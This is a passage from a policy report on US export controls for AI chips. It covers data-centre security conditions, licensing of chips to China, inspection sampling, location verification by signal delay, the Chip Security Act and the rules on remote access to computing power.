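After approval, the data centre had to report every 15 January and 15 July on its current inventory, when chips had arrived and who had received them, how it was using its computing power, and how much each customer was using. Suppliers had to notify the data centre in writing of what they shipped under the authorisation, and companies reexporting chips from third countries sent BIS twice-yearly reports of quantities and values. BIS could therefore compare what suppliers had delivered with what the data centre claimed to hold.

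Suppose suppliers delivered 4,000 chips between January and June and the data centre's operator reported 3,950 in July. BIS would know to ask about the missing 50. But if the operator had sold 50 chips and still reported 4,000, the paperwork would match, and an inspector would have to find the gap on site. Serial numbers would have made this much easier, but the regulation did not require the inventory to list them. The reporting schedule also left time for concealment, since the disappearance of a chip on 2 January need not have shown up in any routine report until 15 July.

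On-site reviews were meant to guard against false paperwork. The data centre had to let officials examine its records on site, and in its signed statement it also agreed to let them check every condition of the approval. The regulation did not specify how often officials would visit or how much notice they would give. BIS expected the programme to receive ten applications. Officials could read ten security plans closely, but judging each plan individually would be much harder with hundreds of applicants.

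### Stricter conditions in the Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 BIS divided the programme into the universal and national approvals described in the previous section, and replaced many of the open-ended descriptions with specific requirements. Approved companies had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security level for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. They also had to apply nine controls from NIST's catalogue, including one that requires testers to try to get past the physical barriers at a building's entrances.

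An outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. BIS would accept only assessors that the FedRAMP programme had accredited and that had already taken a cloud provider through certification at the High level. This gave officials some protection against lenient auditors but also meant that a data centre in Warsaw or Nairobi would have to hire from a small group of firms familiar with American government work.

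A visitor could check some of the physical requirements by walking around. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Companies also had to install hardware and software to detect tampering, plan for someone seizing the chips, and report any theft or loss in transit within 30 days. Every February and August, they had to account for their chips at each facility.

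The staffing rules focused on ties to Macau and the D:5 countries. People who had worked for their governments, armed forces or intelligence services were not to have unescorted access to the data centre, and people who had worked for companies based there needed extra vetting. BIS would judge the applicant's ownership by criteria that the United States uses for contractors with access to classified information.

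The rules on model weights came closest to a measurable security outcome. They applied to the most advanced models with unpublished weights. A company had to store these weights on dedicated devices, work out how fast each connection to those devices needed to send data, and limit the connection to that rate. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months at the permitted rate, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' queries.

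The limit is easy to calculate. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or a trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 15,800,000 ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

Any connection with a limit above about 63 kilobytes per second, which is far slower than ordinary home broadband, would need the extra restrictions. An engineer can check compliance by measuring traffic. The calculation assumes that a thief must copy the full weights, so it would understate the danger if a compressed version were enough.

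The baseline security obligations were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). By then BIS had gone eight months without enforcing the rule, so the obligations were never tested in practice.

### What remains after November 2026

The security conditions probably disappeared with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed most of that rule in November 2026, and neither of the two surviving parts it describes includes the conditions for approved companies. BIS also deleted the legal category for advanced model weights. The limits on extracting weights applied only to that category, so they would have nothing to apply to even if their text had survived.

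The status of the 2024 programme is less clear. BIS created it in a separate, earlier rule, so cancelling the Diffusion Rule would not automatically end it. But the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the programme's eligibility terms, so the programme's current form depends on which wording BIS restored. When BIS announced the November rule, it discussed remote access but did not mention approved data centres.

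It is also unclear whether BIS ever approved a data centre under the programme. The list of approved buyers it published with the October 2024 rule contained none, but the programme began that day. Any later approval should appear in the same list, Supplement No. 7 to Part 748 of the export regulations.

### Conditions for a distrusted buyer

On the day the Diffusion Rule's security obligations would have taken effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security began case-by-case review of exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. It required nine certifications from the exporter. An application without them, or without a commitment to supply them before export, faced a presumption of denial. The same presumption applied to shipments to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere and to reexports to China from third countries. A Chinese firm's data centre in Shanghai could therefore get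 a more favourable review than the same firm's data centre in Kuala Lumpur.

Officials can check the performance ceiling on TPP and memory bandwidth more thoroughly before shipment than any other condition. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment in the United States and confirm that the chips were no more capable than the application stated. The laboratory had to be headquartered in the United States, be free of control by companies from Macau or D:5 countries, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It could earn a fee for the testing, and BIS could disqualify it at any time.

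BIS allowed the laboratory to test a representative sample that it picked itself. How well this works depends on how a seller might cheat. If an entire batch is faster than declared, testing a few chips will reveal it. If a seller mixes a small number of faster chips into the batch, the laboratory needs a much larger sample. Where 1 percent of a large batch is wrong, the chance of finding at least one bad chip is:

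100 chips tested: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

300 chips tested: 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent

The regulation gave no minimum sample size.

Officials could also check the 50 percent volume limit in advance, using sales records. BIS measured it in computing power and counted everything that American customers had received since the chip model went on sale. If American customers had received 600,000 chips, up to 300,000 could go to China and Macau. The exporter needed figures for the whole market, which a chipmaker would have but a distributor might not. The total included chips that American customers had since scrapped, so the ceiling could rise but never fall.

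The exporter also had to certify that the sale would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. Order books can show whether customers are waiting, but the promise about capacity is much harder to test because no record can show what a factory would have made without the Chinese order.

The conditions on use depended mainly on the recipient's word. The recipient described how it would screen customers to keep out military users, weapons programmes and blacklisted companies. It also listed intended remote users located in, or owned from, China, Macau and six other countries, including Russia and Iran. For a cloud company in China, this list would include nearly all its customers. Before granting the licence, BIS could compare the names with its own records, but it could not confirm that no one else would log in. A cloud provider also had to promise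 not to transfer models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application.

Physical security had the weakest test. BIS wrote in its summary of the rule that the recipient must have demonstrated "sufficient security procedures", but the certification only required the exporter to describe the recipient's physical security. BIS set no minimum number of guards and named no security standard. It wrote that it would routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications using methods it considered appropriate, but none of the nine certifications required the recipient to admit inspectors.

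BIS required a trusted data centre, or "validated end user", to allow on-site inspections and report twice a year, while the certifications placed no standing duty on a Chinese buyer to do either. Part of this difference arose because a validated end user could receive repeated shipments under one approval, whereas officials reviewed each Chinese licence separately and could add conditions to it. But reviewing an application reveals little about what happens after delivery. The 2026 rule was strongest on the quality and number of chips sent to China, so it would do much more to limit the country's total computing power than to keep chips from a particular Chinese user.

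### Commitments and their evidence

The table lists what an exporting government could ask for under each kind of commitment. It combines terms from the American rules with others that those rules lacked, such as serial numbers.

| Commitment | Evidence | Who can check it | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody: chips stay at the named site | Inventory by serial number, matched with suppliers' delivery records | Export-control officials or an auditor on site | A listed chip is missing, or turns up elsewhere |
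| Physical security: guards respond to alarms within 15 minutes | Alarm logs and unannounced tests | An independent assessor | Guards take 40 minutes on a Sunday night |
| Cybersecurity: systems meet a named standard | Annual certificate, with the full list of faults found | An accredited assessor | The certificate lapses, or the same serious fault appears two years running |
| Staff vetting: only vetted people enter unescorted | Vetting files compared with door logs | An assessor, with help from the host government on background checks | A badge opens the server room for someone with no file |
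| Model protection: weights cannot leave quickly | Limits for each connection and measured traffic | A specialist security firm | A connection sends data faster than its limit |
| Customer screening: no barred users | Customer files showing ownership, with records of use | Officials or an auditor | A large customer's parent company is unknown |
| Record-keeping: complete reports on fixed dates | The reports, and the records behind them | Officials, from their desks | Totals differ from suppliers' figures |
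| Inspection: officials may enter | Written consent from the buyer and its government, and a log of visits | The officials who visit | The buyer delays a visit or closes off a room |

Record-keeping takes the least effort for officials to check. They learn whether a buyer will allow the inspections it agreed to the first time they ask to visit. Failures of cybersecurity and customer screening are the hardest to detect, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place and a barred customer will try to pass as an acceptable one.

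### Rewriting "adequate security"

Suppose a data centre with 5,000 H100s promises to "maintain adequate security". An official who visits and finds one sleepy guard may consider this inadequate, while the operator may reply that nothing has ever gone missing. Neither is clearly wrong. A version that both could test might read:

> Annex A lists 5,000 chips by serial number. The operator will keep all of them in Hall 2 at the address below. Only people named in Annex B may enter Hall 2 without an escort. Guards will reach the hall within 15 minutes of any alarm, at any hour. Four times a year, an assessor accepted by BIS will visit without notice, check a random sample of chips, compare the door log with Annex B and set off an alarm. At least one visit will take place between midnight and 5 a.m. The assessor will send the results to BIS within ten days. The operator will report any missing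 chip within 72 hours of discovering the loss.

The new wording replaces a judgement about adequacy with facts that an assessor can record. It also protects the operator, because an official who disliked the company could not declare its security inadequate if the guards had arrived in 12 minutes on every test.

The clause still has to allow for ordinary events. If 5 percent of the chips fail each year, the operator will replace 250, or about five a week. Without a procedure for updating Annex A, an honest company would be in breach almost constantly, and officials would get used to ignoring breaches. The operator could log each replacement the same day and keep proof that the old chip was destroyed or returned to the manufacturer. Guards will also occasionally respond late. One slow response might lead to another test within a month, and two in a year might count as a failure, but a missing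 chip with no record would count as a failure immediately.

The wording covers only custody and entry. An operator could pass every test while hackers controlled its network, so cybersecurity and customer screening would need separate clauses.

### Prescribing measures or outcomes

A government can require a buyer to take specific measures, as the Diffusion Rule did by banning windows in server areas. It can instead require a result, such as that no chip leaves the site without permission, and let the buyer decide how to achieve it.

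Prescribed measures are easier to plan for, because a company can calculate the cost before it applies. Two assessors who visit the same building should also reach the same answer. But measures go out of date, and some suit one site better than another. A data centre on a guarded military base, for example, may not need its own patrol. Companies may also take the prescribed measures and ignore a danger that none of them addresses.

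Prescribing outcomes lets operators find cheaper methods and adjust to new threats without waiting for officials to amend a regulation. Small operators might benefit most, since many could show that they still have all their chips but could not afford a FedRAMP assessment. However, serious failures are rare, and the people responsible try to hide them. An operator that reports no thefts for three years may be secure, lucky or unaware of its losses, and by the time a failure is discovered, the chips or weights are gone.

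In 2024 BIS instead let each applicant write its own security plan, then held the company to it. This approach suits a few large, unusual sites, but the plans are hard to compare and each one needs an experienced reader. This approach also favours applicants with good consultants.

Whether officials can observe a failure is probably the best guide to whether a rule should prescribe an outcome or specific measures. Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so a government can require an operator to keep custody of them, check by counting them, and let the operator choose how to secure them. The theft of model weights may leave no visible trace, so waiting for a bad outcome would be reckless. It makes more sense to prescribe security measures and hire testers to try to break in, since they can find weaknesses before a thief does. Customer screening also needs prescribed steps, such as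 identifying a customer's ultimate owner, because a data centre may not discover that it has served a barred user until long after the work is finished.

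## Checking where the chips are

Governments can use location verification to check whether exported chips are still at the address where the buyer promised to keep them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares six methods that governments or companies could have working within about a year. The table gives the paper's ratings. "Novel" means that the technology exists but nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

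| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up only |
| Auditor-directed video walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
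| Location by signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |

### Following the documents

Document tracing starts with a random sample of exported chips. For each one, an auditor checks that the sale was authorised by comparing the licence or licence exception with the invoice, the purchase order, the export filing and the buyer's end-use statement. The auditor then compares these with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the log of the warehouse that received the goods. If two documents give different quantities or addresses, the auditor can ask why.

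Chips get harder to trace through documents with each resale. Some data centres buy directly from Nvidia and others from companies that build servers around its chips. Many buy from resellers, which are numerous, small and spread around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's actions only if they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. Resellers are liable under American law even if they are foreign, but an auditor may need help from a foreign reseller's government to see its records. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think document tracing is mainly useful for confirming that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to barred customers. They rate the method low partly because smugglers can easily forge documents.

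Other methods still depend on these records, because an inspector needs to know which chips should be in the building. BIS's own files are a poor guide, because licence applications and export filings show what suppliers have shipped over the years, not what a site holds today. The general record-keeping rules don't require buyers to keep inventory logs, though the Data Center Validated End User programme did.

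### Inspecting the site

Before an on-site inspection, the operator supplies its licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the server racks, its receiving logs and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. Inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory and take photographs that record the time and place. They then write a report listing any discrepancies, and officials can consult it when the operator next applies for a licence. A surprise visit works only if the operator keeps these records up to date all year, because requesting them beforehand would alert the operator.

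A 2026 criminal case illustrates how an inspection can fail. American prosecutors indicted three men linked to the American server builder Super Micro, including an executive and a senior employee, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for equipment that had already gone to China. During the inspection, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

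If the allegations are true, an inspector could have counted every server, read every label and found nothing wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet against the names supplied beforehand, look for signs of tampering on the labels and confirm that the equipment runs. A stronger test is attestation, in which a chip proves its identity using a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. A replica has no such key. Attestation takes longer than reading a label, so inspectors could read the serial numbers of a large sample and ask for attestation from some of those chips.

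The "high" rating for on-site inspection makes sense only if inspectors test the machines. They must also be able to get in, which depends on the host government as well as the operator. Inspections are expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and for sites where another check has found a problem.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip to detect a large theft. If they choose chips at random from the inventory of a large site, the chance that at least one of them turns out to be missing is:

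1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

Suppose a data centre should have 5,000 chips. If 5 percent are missing, or 250 chips, a sample of 60 will probably reveal it:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 percent

If only 1 percent are missing, or 50 chips, the same sample finds a gap less than half the time:

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45 percent

If 50 of 5,000 chips are missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. A laboratory would need to test about the same number to find the same share of overpowered chips in a shipment to China. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a single missing chip, inspectors would have to check 4,750 of the 5,000. Sampling therefore suits a government worried about bulk smuggling. Repeated visits also help. If 50 chips stay missing all year, four visits that each check a fresh sample of 60 have about a 91 percent chance of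 finding at least one gap.

The calculation assumes that inspectors pick each chip independently, which they can easily fail to do if they choose chips for convenience. Suppose the chips sit eight to a server and a smuggler has removed whole servers. Inspectors who check all the chips in eight servers will cover 64 chips but make only eight independent choices. If 5 percent of the servers are gone, their chance of noticing is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34 percent. Checking one chip in each of 60 servers would give them a much better chance.

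Replicas can also make sampling ineffective. If 250 of the 5,000 chips have been replaced by dummies with convincing stickers, an inspector who only reads labels will not notice that any are missing, however large the sample.

### Cameras and guided tours

Remote video inspections can replace some visits. The operator installs fixed cameras around the racks, and an auditor watches over an encrypted connection that the auditor controls. Each camera holds a cryptographic certificate that identifies it and stamps its pictures with the time and place. Each camera is also in view of another, so anyone who tampers with one appears on the other.

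Arms inspectors have used similar systems for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, keeps cameras at nuclear sites in containers that reveal tampering. United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands. Avellar and Grunewald suggest borrowing another nuclear safeguard, which combines cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around the guarded items. Someone trying to deceive the auditor would then have to fool both at once.

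Some sites have no room for fixed cameras, or their owners are unwilling to install them. An auditor-directed walkthrough can be used instead. An operator employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives instructions over a live link. The auditor might ask to see a particular rack, have a server opened or name 20 serial numbers to find. Staff may also have to hold up a code the auditor has just made up, to show that the video is not an old recording. Afterwards, the auditor compares the footage with the inventory and export documents.

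Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video "medium", below a visit, because operators can stage a scene and software can now generate convincing fake video in real time. Unpredictable requests make deception harder, but an auditor watching by video can't pick up a server to check that it is real. It would help if the chips on camera attested to their identity during the call.

Cameras also show only the places where they are installed. In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and failed to detect its secret weapons programme. A chip inspector could make the same mistake by watching a well-run data centre while the operator sent undeclared chips elsewhere. Comparing sales records with inventories is a better way to find undeclared purchases.

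### Recalling chips at random

BIS could also require owners to send in chips for inspection. It would keep a registry of serial numbers and owners, choose chips at random and tell their owners to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. A shipping deadline of 24 to 48 hours would leave an owner little time to bring a chip back from another country. Staff would check each chip and return it, and BIS could lend a replacement in the meantime. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

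Avellar and Grunewald expect recalling a sample of chips to be a small burden because data centres already replace broken ones. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, an operator with 5,000 chips would replace about 23 a year, so recalling 60 of them would more than triple its usual work. The burden is small only if BIS draws the sample from a much larger group. Recalling 60 of 50,000 chips across a country would add about a quarter to the 225 that operators there would already replace each year. But BIS would then learn about the country as a whole and little about any one company.

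Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The registry is the larger obstacle, since it would have to track chips through resales between foreign companies.

### Timing a chip's answer

Location by signal delay relies on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a chip a message and gets an answer 10 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way:

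10 ÷ 2 = 5 milliseconds

5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres

If the signal travels through ordinary fibre, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. Some special links carry signals faster, so a cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and set the limit at 1,500 kilometres.

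Suppose a buyer has permission to keep chips in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there over ordinary fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond answer therefore rules out Shenzhen. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in either city, because a congested network in Kuala Lumpur could cause the same delay.

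When a site is near a border, the server needs to be close to the site. Hanoi is only about 330 kilometres from the Chinese city of Nanning, so a server in Hanoi would have to receive a reply in less than about 3.3 milliseconds to rule Nanning out. Using several servers narrows the possible area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Even so, the method is much better at showing which region a chip is in than which building, because moving a chip across town would change the delay by only a fraction of a millisecond.

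Without attestation, the server would know only that some machine had answered quickly. A check that ties the answer to one chip works as follows:

1. A trusted "landmark" server, whose position the inspector knows, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to the chip with that identity.
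4. It converts the delay into a maximum distance and compares this with the chip's registered site.

The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip has to sign quickly, since each millisecond it takes adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance.

Chipmakers could add location checks to existing chips through firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Avellar and Grunewald cite an earlier estimate by Brass and Aarne that developing this feature would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the higher server cost would be $12.50 per chip per year. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first.

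The "high" effectiveness rating is a forecast, because the rudimentary version has not been tested against determined smugglers. An operator could distort the timing by interfering with the network, and an intruder who took over a landmark server could falsify the measurements. Avellar and Grunewald propose addressing these weaknesses with a registry that ties each chip to a site and many landmark servers near places with a high risk of diversion.

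The method also gives no information about a chip that has no power or network connection. Chips spend weeks in trucks, ships and warehouses before anyone installs them, and the method can't detect a smuggler diverting a shipment at that stage. Nor can it distinguish a stolen chip from a broken one if neither responds to the landmark server. A missing response is useful evidence only if the rules set a deadline for a delivered chip's first report and limit how long it can then go without reporting unless there is an explanation.

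Avellar and Grunewald would combine the methods. Signal-delay measurements would run continuously as a first check, video would confirm the results periodically, and inspectors would visit when something looked wrong or the risk was high. A proportional system could vary these requirements with the number of chips. A university with 200 chips might only have to let them respond to a landmark server, while a company that wanted 50,000 would also have to accept surprise visits.

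### What the Chip Security Act would require

No American law currently requires location verification for exported chips in general. The bipartisan Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would change that. Its lead sponsors are Republican congressman Bill Huizenga and Republican senator Tom Cotton, and Democratic congressman Bill Foster is the co-lead in the House. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that it would make existing export controls more effective and hinder China from getting the most advanced American chips.

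In June 2026, Huizenga offered the bill as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether the chip had gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country that Commerce named.

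The amendment lets Commerce choose how to check where the chips are. Commerce could require periodic audits at the buyer's site, location checks using landmark servers, or another method it had enough confidence in. It could also accept periodic statements from an American company that all the chips are accounted for, provided the company keeps continuous control over their operation, repair and disposal. That option would suit American cloud companies with data centres abroad.

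Commerce has enough discretion to write either a strict rule or a weak one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. An operator that knows the date can prepare for it. Commerce could require surprise visits, but the definition does not oblige it to.

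Two other provisions bring the bill close to proportional access. Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies according to the risk of diversion. It would also have to send Congress any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that carry the mechanisms. This would not entitle a buyer to more chips, but it would give officials a formal occasion to propose looser controls in exchange for using the mechanisms. Commerce could also record each chip's location and current user, and require companies in the supply chain to provide this information. Random return requests would need such a registry.

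The amendment has these deadlines, all counted from the day the bill becomes law:

- 210 days: Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require.
- 270 days: it publishes proposed regulations.
- One year: it issues the final rule and the requirement takes effect.
- Two years: it completes a first assessment of stronger mechanisms and repeats it annually for three more years.

If the bill became law in mid-December 2026 with these deadlines, the proposed regulations would be due in September 2027 and the final rule that December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a mark-up from July 2025, extended the original deadline for the main requirement from 180 days to one year. As introduced in the U.S. Congress, the bill also required companies to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with, but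 the June 2026 amendment only lets Commerce include a reporting duty in its final rule.

Commerce could waive the requirements altogether if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. It would also have to find that its other export-control powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips without such mechanisms, and to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

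The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would include it in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

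On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill that negotiators from both chambers had agreed. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, lists the Chip Security Act among three chip bills in the text. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) describes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The negotiators may have changed the deadlines and options in Huizenga's June version. The bill was not yet law on 9 December, when the House Rules Committee was due to take it up before final votes in both chambers.

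### Feasibility, back doors and customer trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The sponsors had maintained since May 2025 that the technology already existed.

Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives reportedly took a different view in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review that they answered his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence.

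In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. A year later, two days before its chief executive testified to the Senate, Nvidia made the software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), these companies will have to use it to verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

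The largest supplier is requiring customers to use location checks, so it is hard to argue that they are infeasible. The association's word "untested" is easier to defend. Software that helps an honest operator track its own chips may not catch a dishonest one, and Nvidia would not elaborate when Reuters asked whether the technology could prevent smuggling. A public trial in which independent testers try to deceive the system would answer that question better than either side's assurances.

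The industry worries about back doors because any feature that lets an outsider query a chip also gives attackers something to probe. A badly designed feature could expose a customer's work or let an intruder shut the chip down. The risk depends on what the feature can do. For a location check, the chip has to sign a random number and send it back, which doesn't require access to the customer's data or the power to switch anything off.

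Huizenga's June text stays close to that minimum. It does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area, a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. These limits answer much of the objection but also weaken the bill. If a location check finds a stolen chip in Shenzhen, the chip will keep working, and officials will have to respond by investigating the seller and refusing future exports.

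Customer trust is harder to secure through the wording of the bill. A foreign bank or ministry may accept that a location check is technically harmless and still dislike having its computers report to an American company on behalf of the American government. The bill would not apply to chips inside the United States, so foreign customers would have a duty that their American competitors did not. Nvidia's new requirement also exempts chips inside the United States. Some foreign customers might buy Chinese chips instead.

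The sponsors' text addresses this partly by allowing flexibility. Commerce would have to explain how its rules apply in countries that restrict sending data abroad, and a buyer that refused to run the software might be able to choose audits instead. Some customers might also agree to a location check in return for a larger allocation.

### Guarantees built into the hardware

The methods above detect diversion but leave the response to people. Researchers are also working on hardware-enabled guarantees, chip features that enforce a rule or prove that the owner has followed it. For example, an owner could use a meter on the chip to prove how much computation the chip had performed. A chip could also check its location and stop working outside its permitted region.

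An authorised body could also issue a digital operating licence for a specific chip, with an expiry date. The chip would check the licence's signature and slow down or stop if nobody renewed the licence. A smuggled chip could evade signal-delay checks by avoiding all outside contact, but its licence would eventually expire. Foster said he would introduce legislation in the new year to require licences for operating advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect.

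The industry's worries about back doors are more serious when a system can stop chips from working. An attacker who stole the key that signs the licences could authorise smuggled chips, and one who blocked renewals could shut down a hospital's computers. Owners also hold the chips and have plenty of time to work on them, so the protected parts must withstand attempts to open or alter them. A government would want years of hostile testing before it relied on such a system, and foreign buyers would want to know who held the key.

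Ansari found that on-chip meters are still years away, and the June version of the Chip Security Act has a similarly slow timetable for stronger mechanisms. Commerce would have two years to finish its first assessment and up to two more to require anything it identified, so a law passed in December 2026 might not produce a requirement until December 2030. Chips already sold would also lack any feature that needed new circuits, and inspectors would have to keep checking those chips by other means until the chips wore out.

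## Checking who uses the chips and for what

A chip can pass every location check while being used remotely by a company that American rules bar from buying it. The customer sends data and instructions over a network and receives the results the same way. An inspector who counts the hardware will find all of it at the authorised address, whether the remote user works for a bank in Frankfurt or an AI company in Shenzhen.

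### Why renting was lawful

American rules left this route open for years because BIS did not regard renting as exporting, and its 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing reflected that view. BIS treated software similarly. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company could host a program on an American server and let foreigners use it, as long as they could not download it and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

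A company that rents chips to train an AI model gets much of what it would get by buying them, because it can download the finished weights and keep them after the rental ends. The difference between owning and using a machine mattered more when companies mostly rented servers to run websites. Under the cloud opinions, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could rent thousands of H100s from a Malaysian data centre, although a supplier needed a licence to sell the subsidiary even one.

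### What section 744.24 controls

In November 2026 BIS added section 744.24 to its regulations. Under it, a supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies from Macau or Group D:5. This applies in allied countries too. It does not apply to chips that never leave the United States, since nobody exports them, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The section does not declare that renting is an export, and Wiley's lawyers think it narrows the old opinions without overturning them.

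"Knowledge" has a broad meaning in American export law. Under the long-standing definition in section 772.1 of the regulations, a person knows something if they are aware of a high probability that it is true or will become true. Officials can infer that awareness if the person deliberately ignored known facts or avoided learning them. A server company that reads in the trade press that its buyer's main tenant is a Chinese AI developer, and decides not to ask about it, could have knowledge even if the buyer never told it. A seller that asked sensible questions and received convincing lies would have a much better defence.

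The threshold is 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

TPP is a rate, so the threshold depends on how many chips the customers can use at once, not how long they use them. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 6.1 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold, while one that rents 1,000 for a weekend exceeds it with 48,000 chip-hours.

A customer just below the threshold can do useful work but could not train one of the largest models in a reasonable time. If 760 H100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed, a typical sort of figure for a large training run, they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. Over a year this comes to:

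3 × 10^17 × 31,500,000 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

At that rate, the customer would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights began. The customer could adapt an existing model much sooner, or run a finished one for many users.

Operators cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to run as one by pooling machines, dividing up work and keeping copies of the same data. Unlinked sites count separately, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of five unlinked sites, or 3,500 in all. It would struggle to train a single large model across them, but it could run a copy of a finished model at each site as well as it could run all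 five in one building.

BIS considers where a customer's ultimate parent is based, not only the customer's own address, as it does when a company buys chips. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore counts as Chinese. A Singapore company does not count as Chinese just because Chinese citizens founded it or it has a small Chinese shareholder, as long as its headquarters and ultimate parent are really in Singapore.

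The section exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Unlike many other export rules, the section does not exempt chips that make up only a small part of a foreign product. Morrison Foerster note that a server builder therefore cannot escape the control by putting American chips in a foreign machine.

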